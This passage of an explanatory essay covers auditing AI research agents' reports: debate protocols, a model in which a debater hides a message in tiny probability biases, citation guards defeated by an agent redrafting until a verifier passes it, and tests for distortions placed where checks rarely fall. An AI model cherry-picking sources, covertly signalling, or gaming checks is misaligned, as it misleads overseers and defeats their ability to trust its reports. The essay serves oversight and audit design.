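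In all these studies, judges chose between two answers, one of them marked as correct. Most readers of the stories also had no prior opinion, since the plots were invented. But a school authority may already want the programme to succeed, and the evidence may favour a qualified answer that neither side defends. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions and with judges who already hold strong views.

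### When the opponent also has to search

In the experiments with stories, both debaters had the full text, so each could find and quote whatever the other left out. In open research, nobody has all the evidence, and a debater can quote only what its own search has found. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold in a debate that draws on the published literature.

An opponent might easily expose a very one-sided report. Suppose the opponent has a 20% chance of finding each of the 14 unfavourable studies of the reading programme. If these chances are independent, it will find at least one 96% of the time. But if the report has left out only one important study, the chance is only 20%. The chances also won't be independent if both agents use a search engine that ranks favourable studies first. The opponent may then miss all 14 for the same reason the first agent did.

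The overseer must therefore be careful about what she infers when the opponent finds nothing. Menick and colleagues suggest that debate could support a negative claim if the opponent fails to find a counterexample. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that an unfavourable trial exists. If the opponent would find such a trial 80% of the time, its failure to find one lowers her estimate to 17%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, her estimate falls only to 44%. In the story experiments, the debaters had access to the full text, so their failure to find a counterexample was much stronger evidence that none existed.

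An opponent can also cherry-pick. Each side in the school debate might quote its three best trials, so the overseer would see three for the programme and three against. She would know that the evidence conflicts, but it would look balanced to her even though 14 trials went against the programme and only 6 supported it. Menick and colleagues say that statistical claims require "stronger protocols" than a search for a counterexample.

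### Honest answers that carry something else

A debate that ends in the correct verdict may still influence what the judge learns in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which one debater, A, defends the result of a long computation and another, B, cross-examines A.

The computation has *T* steps, and each produces a 0 or a 1. In each round, A reports the probability that the next value is 1. A random number that neither debater controls then fixes the value according to that probability. B estimates the same probability independently and can challenge A's report if it looks wrong. After a challenge, the judge tests only the disputed step and rejects A's case if the error is large enough. If B never challenges, the final value decides the debate. The judge therefore checks at most one step, which B chooses.

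Small errors never lead to a challenge, and A can use them to send a message. Suppose A knows a hidden fact *Q*, which is either +1 or −1. A adds Δ to every probability it reports if *Q* is +1 and subtracts Δ if *Q* is −1. No single report looks suspicious, but over many rounds the results contain slightly too many 1s or slightly too few.

Holland and colleagues prove that A's chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ is below 1/(16*d*). Here *d* is at least 150 and grows with how strongly small errors can affect the computation's result. They also prove that the information the judge's record reveals about *Q* is at least proportional to

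*h* × min(1, Δ²*T*)

where *h* is the judge's initial uncertainty about *Q*. Doubling the bias quadruples the amount revealed, and doubling the number of rounds doubles it, until the message is largely out. With *d* = 150, the limit on Δ is about 0.0004, so A might report 50.04% instead of 50%. Ignoring constants, it would take nearly six million rounds for Δ²*T* to reach 1.

The result on disclosure assumes that every step has a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and that the judge starts with real uncertainty about *Q*. It also assumes that B is honest and that both debaters estimate each step from enough samples. The theorem concerns what someone could infer from the record, which the judge may still miss or misread.

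One remedy, which makes more work for the judge, is to let B challenge a pattern of errors as well as a single report. B can average A's errors over the last *W* rounds, keeping their signs so that random errors cancel out and a consistent bias remains. If the bias is at least 1/(*d*√*W*), A's chance of winning falls to 1 in 150 or less, while an unbiased debater with a correct case still wins at least 60% of the time. A window of 256 rounds catches biases as small as 1/(16*d*), the largest that previously went unpunished.

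The theorems don't show that debate fails to expose cherry-picking. In the model, A shades probabilities to reveal a true fact, whereas a cherry-picker leaves out documents to give a false impression of the evidence. Holland and colleagues do give an example with selective evidence, in which a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, but their proofs don't model that choice.

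An example in their appendix is closer to choosing citations. A program must find any one of several marked entries in a list. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, and a hidden fact determines which half. Every answer the program can return is correct, but the half it comes from is a clue to the hidden fact. Similarly, a report writer can choose among many accurate quotations, and checking each one's accuracy does not limit what the selection as a whole suggests.

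An overseer could try checking reports for errors that lean in one direction. A slightly overstated claim may be too minor to fail a source check, but if 30 claims are each slightly overstated in the programme's favour and none against it, the pattern is hard to dismiss as random error. It would still not show whether the overstatement was habitual or planned.

### How much of the claim survives

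A program can confirm that a source exists and contains the quoted words, so these are the clearest cases in which a source is easier to verify than the truth of a claim. Checking whether the source supports the claim is usually easier too, because the overseer has to read one document instead of a whole literature. This advantage shrinks as the document gets longer, since a qualification could be anywhere in it, and largely disappears if the overseer lacks the knowledge to recognise one.

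A passed source check is strong evidence that a conclusion is true only if the source is reliable and the writer had little freedom to choose a convenient one. In the school report, the overseer could find every citation accurate and still learn almost nothing about whether the programme works.

An agent can put its conclusion in a form that is easier to challenge. It could list every trial it found that meets a stated standard, mark each as favourable or unfavourable, and claim that the list is complete, instead of writing "most trials favour the programme". An opponent could refute the claim of completeness by finding one missing trial, and could dispute any label by quoting the trial. The overseer would then have to settle a few specific disagreements, each with a document to read. She would still depend on the opponent's search to know that the list was complete, and would still have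 to decide how much weight each trial deserves.

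## How should a source audit be run, and what do its findings show?

An overseer should save the report before she chooses what to check, give every claim some chance of being checked, and search for evidence the report omits. Each distortion she finds shows that one claim lacks the support it seemed to have. Only a pattern across many errors can suggest that the checks shaped them, and she must compare that pattern with the errors writers make when nothing rewards distortion.

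### An audit of the school report

The times in this table are illustrative. They assume that a minor claim takes 15 minutes to check and a decisive one takes half a day.

| Step | Distortion it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Save the text and search logs | Repairs made only to the claims under audit | Logging from the start of the search |
| List every claim | Uncited claims and overstated conclusions | One careful reading of the report |
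| Draw the sample | Distortions placed where no check will fall | Almost nothing |
| Read around each quotation | Clipped quotations, lost hedges, changed scope | Four hours for 16 minor claims, two days for four decisive ones |
| Search independently | Cherry-picking | A day or more for someone who knows the field |
| Widen the audit after a serious finding | Related distortions outside the sample | Up to 46 hours for the other 184 cited pairs |

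The overseer first saves the report, the agent's queries, the pages it opened and the notes its component models passed to each other. She needs copies of the pages because websites change. She does this before choosing which claims to check, because an agent that knew her choices and could still revise the report could correct only those claims. She can also record a hash of the files, a short code computed from their contents, to detect later edits. Developers have to turn on logging before the agent starts, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a missing log.

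Next she lists the claims, including those without a citation. Suppose the school report has 60 uncited claims besides its 200 citation-claim pairs. The verdict that the programme works may well be among the uncited ones, since no single source states it. Software can draft the list, but she should mark the decisive claims herself, because an agent could leave out the weakest. She crosses out each claim in turn and marks it as decisive if the conclusion would no longer stand.

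She draws the sample only after this. Because she may overlook half of the distortions she reads, she checks all four decisive claims, in line with the deterrence calculation. She draws another 12 cited pairs and 4 uncited claims at random, which gives each minor claim a 6% or 7% chance of being checked. For an uncited claim, she looks for a source in the agent's logs and marks the claim as unsupported if there is none. If she can't obtain a cited source, she records the pair as unchecked and does not replace it with an easier one.

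For a minor claim, the auditor reads the paragraphs around the quotation, the source's summary and its definition of the population. For a decisive claim, she reads the whole source, or at least every part that reports results or limitations. She also rereads the report to see what the claim is supposed to prove.

She should start her own search before she studies the report's list of sources, using different search terms and preferably a different search engine. She should also deliberately look for evidence that the programme does not work. She then compares the studies she found with those the agent opened and those it cited. If the agent opened a study but did not cite it, the agent's notes may explain why.

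The overlap between the searches also gives a rough estimate of how many relevant studies both missed. Suppose the agent opened ten relevant studies and she finds eight, including four of the agent's ten. The agent found half of her studies, so its ten may be about half of all the relevant studies, which would make the total about 20. The two searches found 14 between them, so both may have missed about six. This assumes the searches were independent. If both tended to find the same prominent studies, the true total is probably higher.

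If the auditor finds a serious problem, such as a distorted decisive claim, she should widen the audit. She first checks everything else that came from the same source or intermediate note, since one bad summary can produce several errors. She then checks other claims of the same kind. If she finds a second serious distortion with a separate cause, she checks the whole report and reopens earlier reports by the same system. Writing these rules down in advance helps because, under a deadline, she may be tempted to treat a bad finding as an isolated slip.

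### Random and targeted checks

The overseer may have good reasons to suspect particular pairs, such as an ellipsis in a quotation or a log with no record of the agent opening a page it cited. But if she checked only those pairs, an agent could learn to avoid leaving such clues, and she would have no fair estimate of the overall error rate.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose combining random and targeted selection in a different kind of audit. They worry that people at AI companies will stop understanding research that AI increasingly carries out for them. Independent auditors would choose work at random, or because it is important or novel, or because warning signs suggest that nobody reviewed it closely. They would then question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI assistance.

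Random selection works well when failures are common. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, assuming that failures are independent. At a failure rate of 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore expect warning signs to matter more when failures are rare, as they would be for the overseer if only four of her 200 pairs were distorted.

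Two of their rules would work well for source checks. Auditors may drop a targeted audit if they find good evidence of understanding while preparing for it, but they must carry out any audit chosen at random. The overseer should likewise check every randomly drawn pair, even if it looks harmless.

The other rule is to report the two kinds of audit separately. Suppose she checks 12 random pairs and finds one error, then checks eight suspicious pairs and finds four. Only the random pairs can be used to estimate the report's error rate, which comes to about 8%. Pooling all 20 pairs gives 25%, which makes the agent look much worse than it is, and that figure would rise further if she got better at spotting suspicious pairs.

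Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to judge what people understood when they approved the work, not what they learned while preparing for the audit, so the meeting takes place at short notice. Similarly, if the agent responds to a failed source check by finding a better source, the overseer should correct the report but still count the original citation as an error. Otherwise, an agent that fixes every error the overseer catches would appear to have a clean record.

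A failed comprehension audit would pause any release that depends on the work, and repeated failures would suspend the responsible unit's permission to release anything. No AI company has tried this scheme yet, so the case for its selection rules rests on statistical reasoning and arguments about incentives.

### A limit on what a guard lets through

An automated verifier could screen all 200 pairs before the overseer starts reading, but it is hard to decide how far to trust it. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five verifiers judge the same outputs from research agents. The share of citations that each verifier marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

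Much of this difference came from strict verifiers rejecting good citations. The strictest verifier accepted only 25% of the claims that people had labelled as supported. A closer comparison of three verifiers found that they mostly agreed on which citations had support but not on which lacked it. When one verifier flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. An automated audit's error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the audit report names the verifier and says how strict it was.

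Goo and colleagues' remedy is a guard that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to limit how many unsupported citations get through, even if the verifier is imperfect. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations, and the verifier gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim. The overseer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold. The guard flags every new citation that scores at or below it.

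If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. In general, with *n* known unsupported citations and a tolerated miss rate of *α*, the threshold is the score in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Adding 1 to *n* matters when there are few examples. With 25 examples and a target of 90%, a threshold without this correction caught 85% of unsupported citations, while the corrected one caught 92%. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that catches too few.

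The argument holds even with a poor verifier, which has to flag more sound citations to reach the same catch rate. But it depends on new unsupported citations resembling the old ones, and the researchers tested what happens when they don't.

A threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations caught only 37% of 71 hard cases, in which the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. The threshold was set using easier cases, which were mismatched passages from the same scientific papers as the correct ones. The easier cases scored 0.20 on average, and the hard ones scored 0.50.

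A new threshold based on the harder cases restored the 90% catch rate, but it flagged about 46% of the agents' citations. The original threshold had flagged about 3% to 6%, depending on the agent. For the school report, the overseer would have to review about 92 pairs instead of 6 to 12. Contradictory passages are close to the worst case for this verifier, so the review burden for most reports probably lies between these two levels.

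### When the writer adapts to the guard

Unsupported citations can also become harder to catch because the writer's behavior changes. Suppose a distorted citation has a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold. If the agent drafts eight versions and keeps the highest-scoring one, that version gets through with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, assuming the scores are independent. The guard's catch rate falls from 90% to 43%, even though the verifier and threshold are unchanged.

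Training against the verifier can have the same effect more gradually. The guarantee no longer applies once the new errors stop resembling the old examples. Goo and colleagues leave selective citation and writers optimised against the verifier to future work.

When the writer is adaptive, the overseer should set a new threshold using examples sampled from all of the current writer's citations. The researchers recommend labelling at least 200 or so flagged citations from the system in use, but that sample would leave out the distortions she most needs, which are the ones the guard passed, and the threshold would stay too low. Sampling from all citations requires much more labelling. If 5% of citations are unsupported, she would have to label about 4,000 to find 200 unsupported ones, and another round of training could make those examples out of date.

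The random part of her own audit doesn't depend on old errors resembling new ones. If she draws some of the pairs the guard has passed, she gets a current estimate of what it misses, limited mainly by sample size and her own sensitivity. She should keep these results out of the agent's training, or the agent could adapt to her weaknesses too.

### How Richard Evans traced a historian's footnotes

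A libel case decided in London in 2000 shows what a thorough source audit can establish about a human writer. The American historian Deborah Lipstadt had written that David Irving, a British author of popular books on the Second World War, was a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. Irving sued her and her publisher, Penguin Books. English law required the defendants to prove that her claims were true.

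They hired Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, to examine Irving's work. In his expert report, *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*, Evans recalls that historians widely assumed Irving's books met acceptable standards of scholarship. The books had detailed footnotes, and Irving had a reputation for discovering new documents.

*The Holocaust in Court* (Evans, 2003), a lecture about the Irving case, describes how Evans checked Irving's sources. He had about 18 months and two research assistants. They followed the footnotes to the archives and compared the documents with what Irving had written. The court also made Irving hand over his research notes, interview transcripts, letters and diaries. Like an agent's search log, these showed what he had in front of him when he wrote.

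There was far too much material to check in full, so Evans concentrated on what Irving called a chain of authentic documents showing that Hitler had tried to protect the Jews. He examined every item in the chain, a couple of dozen documents or bundles of documents. Since this was Irving's strongest evidence, nobody could say that Evans had picked on a few careless asides. As a "check or control", he also examined Irving's account of the Allied bombing of Dresden.

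Some of the distortions changed only a word or two. In November 1941, the SS leader Heinrich Himmler noted a telephone call about a "Jew transport from Berlin", whose passengers were not to be killed. Irving left out "from Berlin" and presented the note as an order from Hitler that no Jews anywhere should be killed. An American judge at the Nuremberg trials had written "this I doubt" beside one part of a survivor's testimony. Irving quoted him as writing "all this I doubt", which extended the doubt to her whole account of Auschwitz. Anyone with the original documents could easily have found both changes, but few readers had them.

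Irving relied on a copy of a police report that put the number of dead at Dresden at over 200,000, although he had earlier called the document a forgery. The genuine report gave about a tenth of that number. In his own 740-page report, Evans documented dozens of distortions by Irving. He argued that a careless historian's mistakes would have supported different conclusions, whereas Irving's all served the same argument.

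### What the judge inferred

The defendants had to prove that Irving had misrepresented sources and that he had done so deliberately. In the judgment, published by the online case archive Holocaust Denial on Trial, Mr Justice Gray required stronger proof than usual because the charge was so serious. He accepted that historians make mistakes, misread documents and overlook evidence.

Gray then considered the direction of the errors. He found most of the criticisms justified, and in the vast majority of those cases Irving's version put Hitler in a better light. He had seen no case in which Irving misread the evidence to Hitler's disadvantage. He would not have expected genuine mistakes to be so consistent, and he called the consistency a "cogent reason" to think that Irving had slanted the evidence on purpose.

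Besides the direction of the errors, Gray considered how extreme they were and how Irving explained them. He thought one misreading of a handwritten word might have been a slip, but that other errors were too extreme to be innocent. He also found many of Irving's explanations unconvincing. For example, Irving said he had left out one witness's testimony because it was too long, but it ran to no more than five pages.

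The judge also found that Irving applied double standards, accepting doubtful documents that suited him and challenging sound ones that didn't, and the judge took into account Irving's political views and associations. He rejected a few of the criticisms, including one about Irving's use of a statistician's estimates, but concluded that the falsification was "for the most part" deliberate.

An overseer can check an agent's logs for double standards, such as dismissing an unfavourable trial because it had only 60 pupils while relying on a favourable one with 40. The agent's explanations are less useful, because a model can give a plausible reason for an omission even if that reason played no part in it. She should therefore test any explanation against the log. She also has no equivalent of Irving's diaries and speeches, which gave the court evidence of a motive from outside the disputed books.

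The case also shows that the way errors are selected can affect which side they seem to favour. The defendants chose which passages to attack, and they had no reason to list mistakes that made Hitler look worse. Gray's observation still counts as evidence because Irving had every reason to point out such mistakes himself. An overseer who looks only for errors that favour a report's conclusion has no such opponent to correct her. Dresden was not a neutral control, since an inflated death toll supported Irving's comparison of Allied and Nazi crimes. A better control would be a subject on which the writer had nothing to gain.

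### The direction of the errors

Suppose a full audit of the school report finds 12 errors that affect how the programme looks, and 11 of them favour it. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the probability of 11 or more favouring the programme would be

(12 + 1)/2¹² = 13/4,096 ≈ 0.003

There are 12 ways to get exactly one unfavourable error and one way to get none. The result looks like strong evidence that something other than chance produced the pattern, but it does not show what did, and the assumption of an even split may be wrong.

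Honest errors can also skew in one direction. A search that finds favourable studies first gives the agent more favourable material to misread. Models also tend to cite earlier work as support more often than human authors do. Random misreadings can also make a programme look good and lead the agent to conclude that it works, so that the errors favour the conclusion they produced. If the conclusion always followed the majority of the 12 errors, the chance of at least 11 agreeing with it would double to about 0.006.

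The overseer therefore needs a baseline from comparable reports written without the incentive. Ideally, the same model would write about the same questions with the same sources, but before any training against source checks. Suppose 70% of the errors in those reports favour the conclusion. The probability of 11 or more out of 12 is then

12 × 0.7¹¹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹² ≈ 0.085

At a baseline of 80%, the probability is about 0.27, so a result that seemed almost impossible under an even split would occur in more than a quarter of such audits.

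The 70% baseline is itself an estimate. If it came from only 20 errors, 14 of them favourable, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. If both had the same underlying rate, a split at least this lopsided towards the school report would occur about 16% of the time. She would need many more errors, from several reports on each side, to tell a modest extra lean from no extra lean.

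She also has to count errors that share a cause as one. If the 11 favourable errors all came from three misread evaluations and the unfavourable one came from a fourth, she effectively has four errors, three of them favourable. If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least three of four would be favourable 31% of the time. The agent's notes can help her trace errors to a shared cause.

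An auditor can easily sort errors in a way that confirms her suspicion. To reduce this risk, she can ask someone who hasn't read the report whether each error makes the programme look better, worse or neither. She should do the same for the baseline reports and decide how to treat unclear cases before anyone counts the errors.

### The place of the errors

Suppose developers trained the agent with source checks that usually covered a report's main text and rarely its appendices. The school report has 100 pairs in each. The overseer checks them all with equal care and finds 2 errors in the main text and 10 in the appendices. If the 12 errors were equally likely to fall on any pair, at least 10 would fall in the appendices about 1.7% of the time.

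The difficulty of the sources could explain the whole difference. Suppose all 100 pairs in the appendices cite long evaluations, but only 20 in the main text do, and both errors in the main text are among those 20. The error rate for long evaluations is then 10% in both places, and the appendices contain more errors only because they cite more of these hard sources.

If the main text and the appendices each had 50 pairs that cited long evaluations, with one error in the main text and eight in the appendices, source length would not explain the difference. But sources of the same length can still differ in other ways, such as their technical content or how deeply the agent searched for them. Reports by a version of the model that was not trained against the checks give a better comparison. If the gap in errors between appendices and main text is just as large in those reports, the checks are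 probably not the cause.

Corrections alone can also make the main text cleaner, so the overseer should compare the drafts as the agent first wrote them.

If the training checks had a sharp limit, the overseer can run a more precise test. Suppose the verifier used in training read only the first 5,000 characters of each source. A qualification at character 4,900 is about as hard for the agent to find as one at character 5,100, but the verifier could check only the earlier one. If the agent omits qualifications much more often just past the limit, and the version without this training shows no such jump, difficulty in finding them is an unlikely explanation. The jump would suggest that the checks shaped the omissions, but it could come from a rewarded habit as easily as from planning. A single report will contain few qualifications this close to the limit, so the overseer would have to pool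 results from many reports.
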